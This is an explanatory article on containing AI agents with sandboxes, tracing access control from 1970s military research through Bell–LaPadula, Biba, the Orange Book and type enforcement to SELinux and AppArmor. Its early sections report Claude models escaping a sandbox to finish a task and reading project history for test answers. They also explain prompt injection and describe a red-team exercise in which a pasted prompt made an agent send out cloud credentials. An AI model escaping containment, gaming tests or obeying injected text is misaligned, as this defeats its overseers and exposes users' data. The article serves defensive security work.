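# Sandboxing AI agents: mandatory access control, browser isolation and the limits of containment

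## What a sandbox does, and why AI agents need one

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions the code inside it can use. The limits hold whatever the code tries to do. Browsers run web pages in sandboxes, phones run apps in them, and developers now run AI agents in them. An agent here is a language model that acts by repeatedly calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a file editor.

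*Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a definition from 2000 in which an untrusted application gets only essential permissions and usually cannot access the file system or the network. Its example is the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page. A broader definition from 2015 covers any restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing resources it isn't authorized to use. Much of the thinking behind both definitions goes back to US military computing of the 1970s and 1980s.

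An agent that cannot open files or run commands is of little use for programming or office work, but every permission that makes it more useful also increases the damage it could do. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could cause. A sandbox is meant to limit that harm. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible harm has grown with the models' abilities and access. The company says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to allow a year earlier.

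### Processes, the kernel and system calls

The US National Computer Security Center's *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* (1988) defines a process as "a program in execution". A process can calculate in its own memory, but it can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware for all processes. A request from a process to the kernel, for example to open a file, is a system call. The Linux man-pages entry *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the "fundamental interface" between an application and the kernel.

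That interface is a natural place for a check, because a check inside the kernel applies to every program that makes a system call. Programs usually make these calls through library functions, but a check there would miss any program that called the kernel directly. Some sandboxes also give the code a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, so that even full control of that kernel does not give the code access to the real machine's files.

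### Who may change the rules

Security engineers call the active party in an access, such as a person or a process, the subject, and what it acts on, such as a file or a directory, the object. A policy is the set of written rules for what each subject may do to each object. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux*, the manual for a security system inside the Linux kernel, reduces this to the question of whether a given subject may do a given action to a given object. An example is whether a web server may read the files in users' home directories.

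Systems differ in who can change the access rules. Under discretionary access control, a file's owner can change them, and so can any program the owner runs. For example, an employee who keeps a reading list in her home directory on a shared Linux machine can make the file readable by everyone with one command, without anyone else's approval. The Fedora Project warns in a draft guide to SELinux that users could even do this to their whole home directory.

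Now suppose she also works on a Top Secret report. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that neither users nor their programs can change, and the system enforces them against everyone, "owners included" (Rutgers University course notes). The report carries a label, each user has a clearance, and the kernel compares the two on every access. Even if she wrote the report, she cannot give access to a colleague who lacks the clearance.

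The 1988 glossary defined mandatory control only by such labels and clearances. Researchers at the US National Security Agency later found this too narrow. Their paper *The Inevitability of Failure* (Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues, 1998) defines a policy as mandatory whenever an administrator tightly controls both its logic and the security attributes it relies on. A rule that a web server may read the company's web pages but nothing in anyone's home directory then counts as mandatory, even though no classified information is involved. This wider definition is more useful for agents because they mostly handle ordinary business and personal files.

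The difference between discretionary and mandatory control matters most when the subject is a program. Under discretionary control, every program a user runs inherits that user's permissions. A file converter that our employee downloads can read whatever she can read, and it can also change the permissions on her files. Loscocco and colleagues pointed out that it may do this without her approval or knowledge, so being careful does not protect her. A mandatory policy limits the damage. Red Hat explains that if an attacker takes over a web server on a machine that runs SELinux, the attacker still cannot use it to read home directories unless somebody has added a rule that allows it. SELinux checks its own rules after the ordinary permissions, and both must allow the access.

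Loscocco and colleagues thought mandatory rules would help even on a personal computer, where the user and the administrator are often the same person, provided the system separates that person's everyday role from the administrator's role. A program started in the everyday role then cannot change the rules. Much the same applies to an agent running on a developer's laptop.

### What has to work for a rule to hold

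A written policy does nothing by itself. Loscocco and colleagues divide the machinery into a decider, which looks up the rules and returns an answer, and an enforcer, which sends each request to the decider and carries out the answer. An attacker can defeat this arrangement by tampering with the rules or the other inputs to the decision, by impersonating the decider, or by finding a way around the enforcer. (The classic name for a component that checks every access and resists such attacks is the reference monitor.)

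The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the policy. A small one is better because there is less in it to go wrong. The National Computer Security Center added that correct enforcement also depends on what administrators type in. If an administrator gives someone the wrong clearance, even a system with no flaws will enforce that clearance.

An escape happens when code in a sandbox gains access that the policy should have denied. Harm done through access the policy allowed is not an escape, though the loss may be just as large. The usual principle for writing a policy is least privilege, which means giving each subject only the access its authorized task requires.

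### What an agent is, and why its code does not settle what it will do

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as one or more generative models and the "scaffolding software" that gives them tools. The user writes a task in ordinary language, and the scaffolding passes it to the model with descriptions of the tools. The model produces text, which may include a tool call, such as a command to run or a page to fetch. The scaffolding carries out the call and adds the result to the context, the text the model receives as input for its next step. This loop repeats until the task is done.

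*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary in a file. The agent might search the mail, retrieve some messages and write to the disk, although nobody wrote a program for that task.

A developer builds a conventional app for a fixed set of purposes, and an analyst can study the code to see which permissions it needs and whether it asks for too many. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this method fails for agents because an agent has no fixed program to study and in effect writes many programs as it goes. The scaffolding does have fixed code, but an analyst who reads it learns only that it will run the model's tool calls. The calls themselves depend on the task, the randomness in how models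 generate text, and everything the tools have returned so far.

Their second example shows how quickly the permissions an agent needs can change. A user tells a browser agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but not write. While reading, it may learn from the page that the issue depends on another one and decide to summarize both, a change the user would probably welcome.

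Conventional software is not wholly predictable either. A browser runs scripts that it has just downloaded, and Loscocco and colleagues warned in 1998 that the distinction between data and code was vanishing. Christodorescu and colleagues draw a comparison in which agents, unlike browsers, lack a dependable record of where their instructions came from. A web script usually arrives from an explicit address, but once a sentence is in a model's context, it is hard to establish whose instruction it was.

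### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the dangers by source. One source is the user. Some users carelessly ask an agent to get around a check that annoys them or to run a destructive command they do not understand, and a few intend harm.

The model itself may also do something harmful that no one requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer obvious errors, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

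The remaining source is an outside attacker. Some attacks target the software around the model in conventional ways. A newer kind, called prompt injection since 2022, places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

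The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as content. Developers can reduce the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its user's instructions or by labeling outside text as data, but David C doubts that such measures will ever prevent every attack.

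The article proposes treating the model as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that a successful attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and should restrict those tools with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. Filtering out all embedded instructions would not solve the problem, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation, for example, is outside text that is supposed to change an agent's behaviour.

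These three categories are useful for listing what can go wrong but less useful for sorting actual incidents. For example, harm from a model in which somebody has planted a backdoor could reasonably be classed as either an outside attack or the model's own misbehaviour. NIST uses different categories, including a separate one for such models.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. This case is even harder to classify, because an attacker wrote the instruction, a careless user passed it on and the model carried it out. The instruction came from the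 user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

Twenty-five runs of one prompt do not show how often such tricks work in general, but the controls that Anthropic recommends for this case do not depend on that rate. One is a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach, and the other is a network rule that blocks the transfer. Neither requires anyone to determine whether a user, the model or an attacker initiated the transfer. This is the main attraction of containment, since credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it. Loscocco and colleagues had reasoned in the same way about ordinary programs when they declined to separate flawed software from malicious software, since either may act against the user's intent.

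Defences that depend on judgement can fail even when they are good. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since followed, in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. Human judgement can be weak too, since users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code showed them. Containment also has drawbacks. Blocking a file prevents legitimate uses of it, and an agent can still do damage with whatever the policy allows. NIST asked developers and researchers about agent security, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

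### An example: the supplier spreadsheet

Suppose a buyer at a small manufacturer asks an agent to find companies on the open web that sell a certain kind of pump, and to enter their names, delivery times and list prices in a spreadsheet. The same spreadsheet holds the confidential prices that the firm pays its present suppliers. Under least privilege, the task comes to roughly this:

- The agent must be able to read the buyer's request, the spreadsheet, search results, and the public pages and price lists of possible suppliers.
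- It must be able to write in the empty supplier rows, and in a temporary folder for documents it downloads.
- It must be able to contact a search engine, the suppliers' websites and, if the model runs on another company's servers, those servers.
- It has no need to change the confidential prices, or to touch the buyer's other files, email, saved passwords and logged-in accounts, the other machines on the firm's network, or the settings of its own sandbox.

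The agent has to open the file that contains the confidential prices. The websites pose a different problem. Egress control limits what may leave a sandbox over the network and where it may go. It often uses an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations, with everything else denied. The buyer could put the search engine on the list at the start, but not the suppliers, because the agent's task is to find them.

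Each source of harm is easy to picture. The buyer might carelessly tell the agent to send the whole spreadsheet to the most promising suppliers and ask for quotes. The model might overwrite the confidential column while tidying up the table. Or a supplier's web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for the agent to report what the firm pays now.

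## The confinement problem and military access control, 1972 to 1988

The buyer wants to give private data to a program that may misuse it. In 1972 the US Air Force had a similar worry about the people who shared its computers. It usually cleared every user of a machine for the most sensitive data on it, or bought separate machines, and both were expensive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a panel's plan for letting people with different clearances use one machine at the same time.

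The panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get around the controls. Guards and locked doors do not stop this user, and the designers of existing systems had tried only to contain accidents. "Tiger teams", groups that test a system by attacking it, had succeeded in every known attempt. Anderson added that even a failed attack would have proved little, since the team might have missed a flaw.

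### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed that the system check every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The reference monitor is the abstract form of this check. The hardware and software that implement it must meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

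The mechanism must be small because nobody can confirm that it works in every case without examining all of it. Anderson also concluded that if the system suspends the checks for a program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must also resist tampering and be small enough to test. Later designers had difficulty with this requirement.

GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, met none of the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson made a similar criticism of every other commercial system of the time and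 saw little chance of securing a system after its designers had finished it.

### Leaks from a program that needs the data

A monitor can keep a program away from files it does not need, but the program could still leak the data it does need. Lampson (1973) addressed this risk in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that somebody else owns, such as one that calculates taxes. The customer can detect bad work from wrong answers, but will generally see no sign if the service passes the data to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A solution had to stop any program from leaking, but it did not have to let every program finish its work.

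Lampson listed ways in which a service could leak, and sorted the channels into three classes:

- Storage channels use anything the operating system stores that the service can alter and an outside program can read. The service might write the data to a file in its owner's directory. It might not even need permission to write. If the system locks files while they are in use, the owner's program can find out whether a certain file is locked, and the answer conveys one bit.
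- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner must receive a copy, and the amount charged can encode some of the customer's data.
- Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended as a means of communication. By varying how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, the service can change the speed of the machine, and another program can measure the change.

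Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, and use the name timing channels for those that depend on speed or delay.

Lampson's simplest remedy was to forbid the confined program to call any other program, including the operating system, which works but is quite impractical. He relaxed the rule so that a confined program may call others if each is also confined or trusted not to leak. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its designers have to find and close every channel.

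For bills and machine load, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. The customer might work out the bill from a published price list. The operating system might slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic so that the program's effect on the machine matches what the customer specified. Lampson accepted that this could waste machine resources, and that a customer might prefer to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate. Even a very small effect on the machine can carry a message reliably with a suitable code, although sending it may take a long time.

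The requests that the buyer's agent sends to suppliers' websites are a legitimate channel in this sense. The agent has to send them, but its choice of sites or search terms could encode a confidential price. To mask this channel, the buyer would have to decide on the requests in advance, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to do.

### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

A reference monitor needs a policy to enforce. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports that gave precise definitions of security and compromise. They wrote for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that worked for the Air Force. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) restates the resulting rules compactly. Write sl(s) for the security level of a subject s and sl(o) for that of an object o. Then:

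- s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s) (no read up).
- s may write to o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o) (no write down).

The ban on writing down protects against programs that cannot be trusted. The Air Force could investigate a person before granting a Top Secret clearance, but it could not investigate every program that the person ran. One of them might be a Trojan horse, a program that does hidden harm with its user's permissions. Under these rules, a Trojan horse can read a secret but cannot copy it to a lower level. The rules therefore close Lampson's storage channels, provided that everywhere a program could store a bit has a label. They do not stop a program from leaking information through bills or machine load.

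Nor do they prevent sabotage, since an Unclassified program may overwrite a Top Secret file that it cannot read. Kenneth Biba, who wrote the MITRE report, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. No single security level achieves both. Biba therefore gave each subject and object a separate integrity level, il, and reversed the inequalities:

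- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o) (no read down).
- s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s) (no write up).

The ban on reading down prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program picks up bad data or a doctored subroutine and then damages something important. To see why, suppose information passes along a chain in which subject s₁ reads object o₁ and writes object o₂, subject s₂ reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on. At every step il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ), so information can never reach an object of higher integrity than the one it came from. The same idea is useful outside the military. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, mentions telephone companies that want their billing system to monitor the switching system without being able to affect it.

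MITRE also considered less strict policies. Under a low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy object it has read. A program can therefore lose write access to its own files while running, and must be restarted to regain it. Under a ring policy, levels stay fixed and subjects may read anything, so each program must check what it reads. MITRE recommended the strict rules, but expected some users to find them too cumbersome and admitted that they do little against unintentional errors by privileged programs.

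### A worked example

In military use, a label has two parts, a rank and a set of categories that mark subject areas. With two ranks, Confidential and Secret, and two categories, logistics and budget, there are eight labels, because each rank can be paired with four sets of categories (none, either one, or both). One label is less than or equal to another if its rank is no higher and the other label includes all its categories. Some pairs have no order. For example, neither "Secret, logistics" nor "Secret, budget" is above the other. This ordering is a lattice, which means that any two labels have a lowest label at or above them both and a highest label at or below them both.

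The table shows what a process labelled "Secret, logistics" may do with files under each model, and what it may still do if an administrator applies both models using the same labels for secrecy and integrity.

| Label of the file | Bell–LaPadula | Biba | Both, same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential, no category | read | write | nothing |
| Confidential, logistics | read | write | nothing |
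| Confidential, budget | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Confidential, logistics and budget | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Secret, no category | read | write | nothing |
| Secret, logistics | read and write | read and write | read and write |
| Secret, budget | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Secret, logistics and budget | write | read | nothing |

If the same labels serve both purposes, every access must satisfy an inequality in each direction, so the subject and object must have equal labels. As Ray (2018) points out in lecture notes for Colorado State University, no information can then flow between classes.

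Separate labels for secrecy and integrity allow more access. With eight possible labels on each scale, a file can have any of 64 combinations. A process labeled "Secret, logistics" on both scales can read files with 8 of these combinations and write to files with 8. Only one combination allows both, and 49 allow neither. These figures count label combinations rather than files, so the rules would block much less in an office where most files have the same labels as the process.

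Either model would block the pump buyer's agent from doing its task. Supplier web pages have low integrity, so an agent that can write to the firm's spreadsheet is not allowed to read them. The spreadsheet is confidential, so an agent that has read it is not allowed to send a request to a public website. Each ban would stop a real attack but would also prevent the agent from finding any suppliers.

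### What one can prove about a policy

Under discretionary control, owners can give rights to other people, who may be able to pass them on. An owner might therefore want to know where a right could end up before giving it away. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general method can determine this.

Their model is a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. The cell P[s, o] contains the rights that s has over o. Commands change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One command might let the owner of a file give a friend the right to read it. Write Q₀ →* Q if some sequence of commands leads from the starting state Q₀ to the state Q. The definition is then:

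Let P[s, o] be the cell of the access matrix that lists the rights subject s has over object o. An initial state Q₀ is unsafe for a right r if zero or more commands can lead from Q₀ to a state Q in which some command can enter r into a cell that did not contain it.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Harrison and colleagues build a protection system that imitates it, with a subject for each square of the tape, a right for each symbol and commands for the machine's moves. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so none can determine for every protection system whether a right will leak. They also show that the question is undecidable even for one particular system whose starting state varies.

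Harrison and colleagues noted that their result does not rule out proofs about individual systems. They gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, although they thought such systems unrealistic. The question is also decidable if commands cannot create anything, but answering it probably takes exponential time. This difficulty is a good reason to prefer simple rules. With fixed labels, an analyst can tell whether the policy permits an access by comparing two labels, without tracing sequences of commands. MITRE gave simplicity as one reason for recommending strict integrity.

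All of these models are about access, but as Lampson had shown, information can also move through side effects. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what users can observe. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H if nothing that members of G do changes what members of H see. Let w be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence without the commands from G, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with H if and only if, for every w and every u in H:

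out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u)

Suppose G and H are groups of users, and G has Top Secret clearance while H has none. If a member of G creates a file and a member of H then tries to create one with the same name, the member of H gets an error message. Nobody has read a forbidden file, but G has interfered with H because the message would not have appeared without G's command.

Checking a model for noninterference can reveal storage channels that a designer forgot to label. It reveals timing channels only if the model's outputs include time, and a proof about the model applies to the real machine only if the code matches the model. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside the problems of identifying users, tolerating faults and preventing people from inferring secrets from permitted information. Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs, so a monitor that observes only one cannot test it directly.

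### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense turned this research into a grading scheme for computer systems, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. In *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, a personal account of its development, Schaefer recalls a powder-blue draft in May 1982, then white and olive-green ones, before the orange draft of August 1983 that gave the Orange Book its name. The criteria became a Defense Department standard in December 1985. A system's grade depends on what it does and how much evidence there is that it does it correctly.

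| Class | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that fail to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary access control |
| C2 | Individual accountability and audit records |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control |
| B2 | A formal model of the policy, mandatory control over all resources, and a search for covert storage channels |
| B3 | A reference monitor small enough for thorough analysis, and a search for timing channels as well |
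| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification of the design and verification against the policy model |

The Orange Book did not require developers to eliminate covert channels. Its guidelines classed a bandwidth above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and one below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. They also advised that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds.

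Whether 1 bit per second is slow depends on the length of the secret. A page of 2,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take about four and a half hours to leak. A 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes. One of the buyer's confidential prices, if it is a whole number of dollars below a million, fits in 20 bits and would take 20 seconds.

### Hardy's compiler

Labels and clearances were designed to protect secrets, but much everyday damage has nothing to do with secrecy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company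 on which language features people used and wrote them to another file in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

That directory also contained the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler's license covered the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

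It is hard to say which part was at fault. Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. Checking for the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the directory gained a new one. The code had been correct until the staff granted the license.

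Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its license, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them. Soon, however, some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and other things besides files needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

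Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not supply one, even if they knew the file's name. Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than comparable ones built on access lists, and that they ran well. He was senior architect at a company that made a capability system, KeyKOS, so his comparison is not impartial.

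Capabilities would help less with an agent. The compiler's programmers knew in advance which output was statistics and which was debugging information, so they could assign the right capability to each. An agent's developers cannot do this, because the model determines what to send where as it runs, and injected text can influence the result.

### Exemptions, evaluations and remaining channels

The compiler's license exempted a program that the staff considered safe, and military systems needed exemptions too. Suppose an officer approves the release of one harmless paragraph from a Secret report. A program that copies it into an Unclassified file breaks the rule against writing down. For such jobs, designers used "trusted processes", programs that could violate the general policy. Multics, a large time-sharing system, also allowed someone with special privilege to change an object's label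 while the object was in use, according to *Multics Design Document MDD-002*. For everyone else, the label was permanent during that time.

Goguen and Meseguer called it "unnecessarily dangerous" to let trusted processes run without restrictions, and wanted a precise policy for each one. Anderson's reasoning implied that every trusted process was part of the security apparatus and needed as much scrutiny as the reference monitor itself. Type enforcement, proposed in 1985, was partly meant to limit each trusted process to the access its task required.

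Progress on secure systems was slow. Carl Landwehr's *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (1981) found that after more than a decade of work only a few were approaching production. Anderson's 1972 study had named Multics as one of the best starting points for a secure system. The Air Force later used Multics for data of several classifications, but only where it assumed there were no malicious users, because nobody had proved the controls fully effective. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) came fourteen years after Anderson's study, although much of that time went into research and redesign.

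The evaluation also covered only one release of Multics, with changes made specifically for class B2, in its most secure configuration and on two families of Honeywell machines. It did not extend to later releases, which made certification expensive for any product that changed often. Developers had to keep the documents, tests and analysis up to date as well as the code, and at A1 they also had to maintain a formal specification.

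Covert channels remained even in carefully built systems. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs does not remove them. A file lock, for example, prevents two programs from corrupting the same file, but it also reveals that the file is in use. Developers could eliminate some channels by giving up shared resources, but this would slow the system considerably. More often they estimated how fast a channel could leak, then added delays or noise to slow it down and kept records of its use. In principle, a system could close timing channels by giving each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity, but a user at a terminal could still time events with a watch.

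## From type enforcement to SELinux, and the trouble with writing policies, 1985 to 2026

Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed type enforcement in 1985, while designing the Secure Ada Target, a secure computer for Honeywell. Early versions of the design used integrity levels much like Biba's. Boebert and Kain dropped them after studying the routine job of printing a document with its classification at the top and bottom of every page.

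Three programs do this job. A user's program produces the text, a labeller adds the markings, and an output program sends the result to the printer. The user's program may be hostile, so the system must ensure that only marked text reaches the printer and that nothing changes the markings on the way.

Integrity levels do this badly. If marked text has the same level as unmarked text, or a lower one, a hostile program that can write the unmarked text can also tamper with the markings. If marked text has a higher level, the labeller must read low-integrity text and write high-integrity text, which the rules forbid unless it is exempted as a trusted process. Boebert and Kain concluded that every step of the job would need this exemption.

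Under type enforcement, each running program belongs to a domain and each object has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. For the printing job the table is short:

| Domain | Unmarked text | Marked text |
|---|---|---|
| User's program | read and write | nothing |
| Labeller | read | read and write |
| Output program | nothing | read |

Another table controls which domains may start programs in which other domains. The user's program may call the labeller, and the labeller may call the output program, but the user's program may not call the output program directly.

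Domains and types have no order, so no program in this example needs an exemption. The table also makes the security argument easier to check, because it shows that only the labeller can write marked text. The remaining work is to verify the labeller's code and to inspect and test the output program. The Secure Ada Target also kept secrecy levels and access lists, and its table could only remove rights that those levels and lists had granted.

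However, somebody has to fill in the table. Ten years later, Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995) reported in *Practical Domain and Type Enforcement for UNIX* that type enforcement on its own took significant work to administer and had not been widely adopted. They proposed an enhanced version meant to be simpler and more compatible with existing systems.

### Flask: separating the decision from its enforcement

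The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted mandatory controls that ordinary operating systems could adopt, but no single policy was likely to suit everyone. With Secure Computing Corporation and the University of Utah, it developed a design that lets an administrator replace the policy without rewriting the rest of the system. *The Flask Security Architecture* (Spencer, Smalley and colleagues, 1998) describes the design's two kinds of component. The security server makes decisions based on the policy, and object managers, such as the part of the system that handles files, enforce them.

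Each subject and object has a label, which object managers handle only as a number. To check a request, an object manager sends the security server the subject's number, the object's number and the requested permission, and receives a yes or no. Because object managers never interpret labels, a policy with a completely different kind of label requires changes only to the security server. Object managers cache recent answers to save time.

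Stored answers cause trouble when the policy changes. Unix, for example, checks whether a program may write to a file when the program opens it. The permission stays with the open file, so the program can keep writing even if the rules later change. In Flask, the security server notifies every object manager that the change affects, and each one reports when it has finished updating. Untrusted software must not be able to delay this. In the prototype, only the microkernel, the small core of the system, could withdraw permissions from operations already in progress.

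Spencer and colleagues did not think capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, could enforce a mandatory policy on their own. Such a policy has to control how access spreads, but whoever holds a capability decides who gets it next. They accepted capabilities as a way to limit privilege if the system also checked each use against the policy.

### SELinux and the Linux hooks

The NSA built the Flask design into Linux and released the result, SELinux, in December 2000. Loscocco and Smalley (2001) argued in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* that mandatory control had stayed out of mainstream systems partly because designers had tied it to clearances and classifications. SELinux relies mainly on type enforcement instead. Its labels contain a type, a user identity and a role, and may include a secrecy level.

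SELinux was one of several competing security projects for Linux. When the NSA presented it to the kernel's developers in 2001, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, accepted the need for better access control but did not want to choose among the projects. He asked for a general interface that would let any project plug in its own module. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the result, a set of hooks at which the kernel calls the active module to check whether an access is allowed.

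The obvious place for a hook is the system call, but a check there can go wrong. A program asks for a file by name, and between the check and the access another program may make that name refer to a different file. Wright and colleagues therefore put the hooks deeper in the kernel, just before it uses the object, when it has already worked out which file the name refers to. Most hooks can only deny what the ordinary permissions allow. This kept the changes to Linux small, and SELinux became part of the standard kernel in 2003. (Landlock, a later Linux sandbox, uses the same interface, while seccomp filters system calls.)

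### One decision, step by step

Suppose a machine runs a web server under SELinux. Its policy includes these two lines, slightly simplified:

```
type_transition init_t httpd_exec_t : process httpd_t;
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file { getattr open read };
```

The first line means that when a process in the domain `init_t` runs a program file of type `httpd_exec_t`, the process moves into the domain `httpd_t`. The second allows a process in `httpd_t` to open and read ordinary files of type `httpd_sys_content_t` and look up their attributes.

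1. When the machine starts, a process in `init_t` runs the web server's program file. SELinux applies the first line and gives the server the domain `httpd_t`. Other rules must allow this change, and must also accept that particular type of program file as an entry point to the domain. Otherwise an attacker could gain the server's permissions by running some other program in its domain.
2. A visitor requests a page, and the server makes a system call to open the file. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions. If they allow the access, it reaches the hook.
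3. SELinux compares the label of the process, which might be `system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0`, with that of the file, `system_u:object_r:httpd_sys_content_t:s0`. The fields are user, role, type and level. For this decision the third field matters most.
4. SELinux looks in its cache for an answer. If there is none, it consults the policy, finds the second line and allows the access.
5. Later an attacker takes over the server and tries to open a document in someone's home directory, which has the type `user_home_t`. No rule allows `httpd_t` to read that type, so SELinux refuses. Nobody had to write a rule against it. The server gets an ordinary "permission denied" error, and the kernel normally records the denial in a log.

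An administrator could create a domain for the pump buyer's agent in the same way, but would first have to give the spreadsheet its own type, since most documents in a home directory share the same type. Even then, the rule would cover the whole file, so SELinux cannot let the agent fill in the supplier rows while protecting the confidential prices in the next column.

### AppArmor and the origin of Seatbelt

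AppArmor, which began as SubDomain around 2000, identifies files by path instead of by label. An administrator writes a profile for each program that lists the files it may use. The line `/srv/www/** r,` lets a web server read everything under `/srv/www`. Such a profile is easier to read than an SELinux policy because it uses names that administrators already know.

On Linux, though, a file can have more than one name, and a program that AppArmor keeps from a file under one name may be able to open it under another that its profile permits. An SELinux label stays with the file whatever its name is, but labels cause other problems. For example, a page that an administrator moves from a home directory to the web directory can keep its old label, and the server then cannot read it.

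According to AppArmor's own comparison of the two, AppArmor is designed mainly to isolate particular applications, while SELinux covers the whole system. SELinux uses 217 of the Linux hooks, more than AppArmor does, but the comparison says this count is not a simple measure of quality. When Novell owned the SUSE version of Linux, it promoted AppArmor as the easier alternative. In February 2025 openSUSE Tumbleweed, a community version, switched new installations from AppArmor to SELinux.

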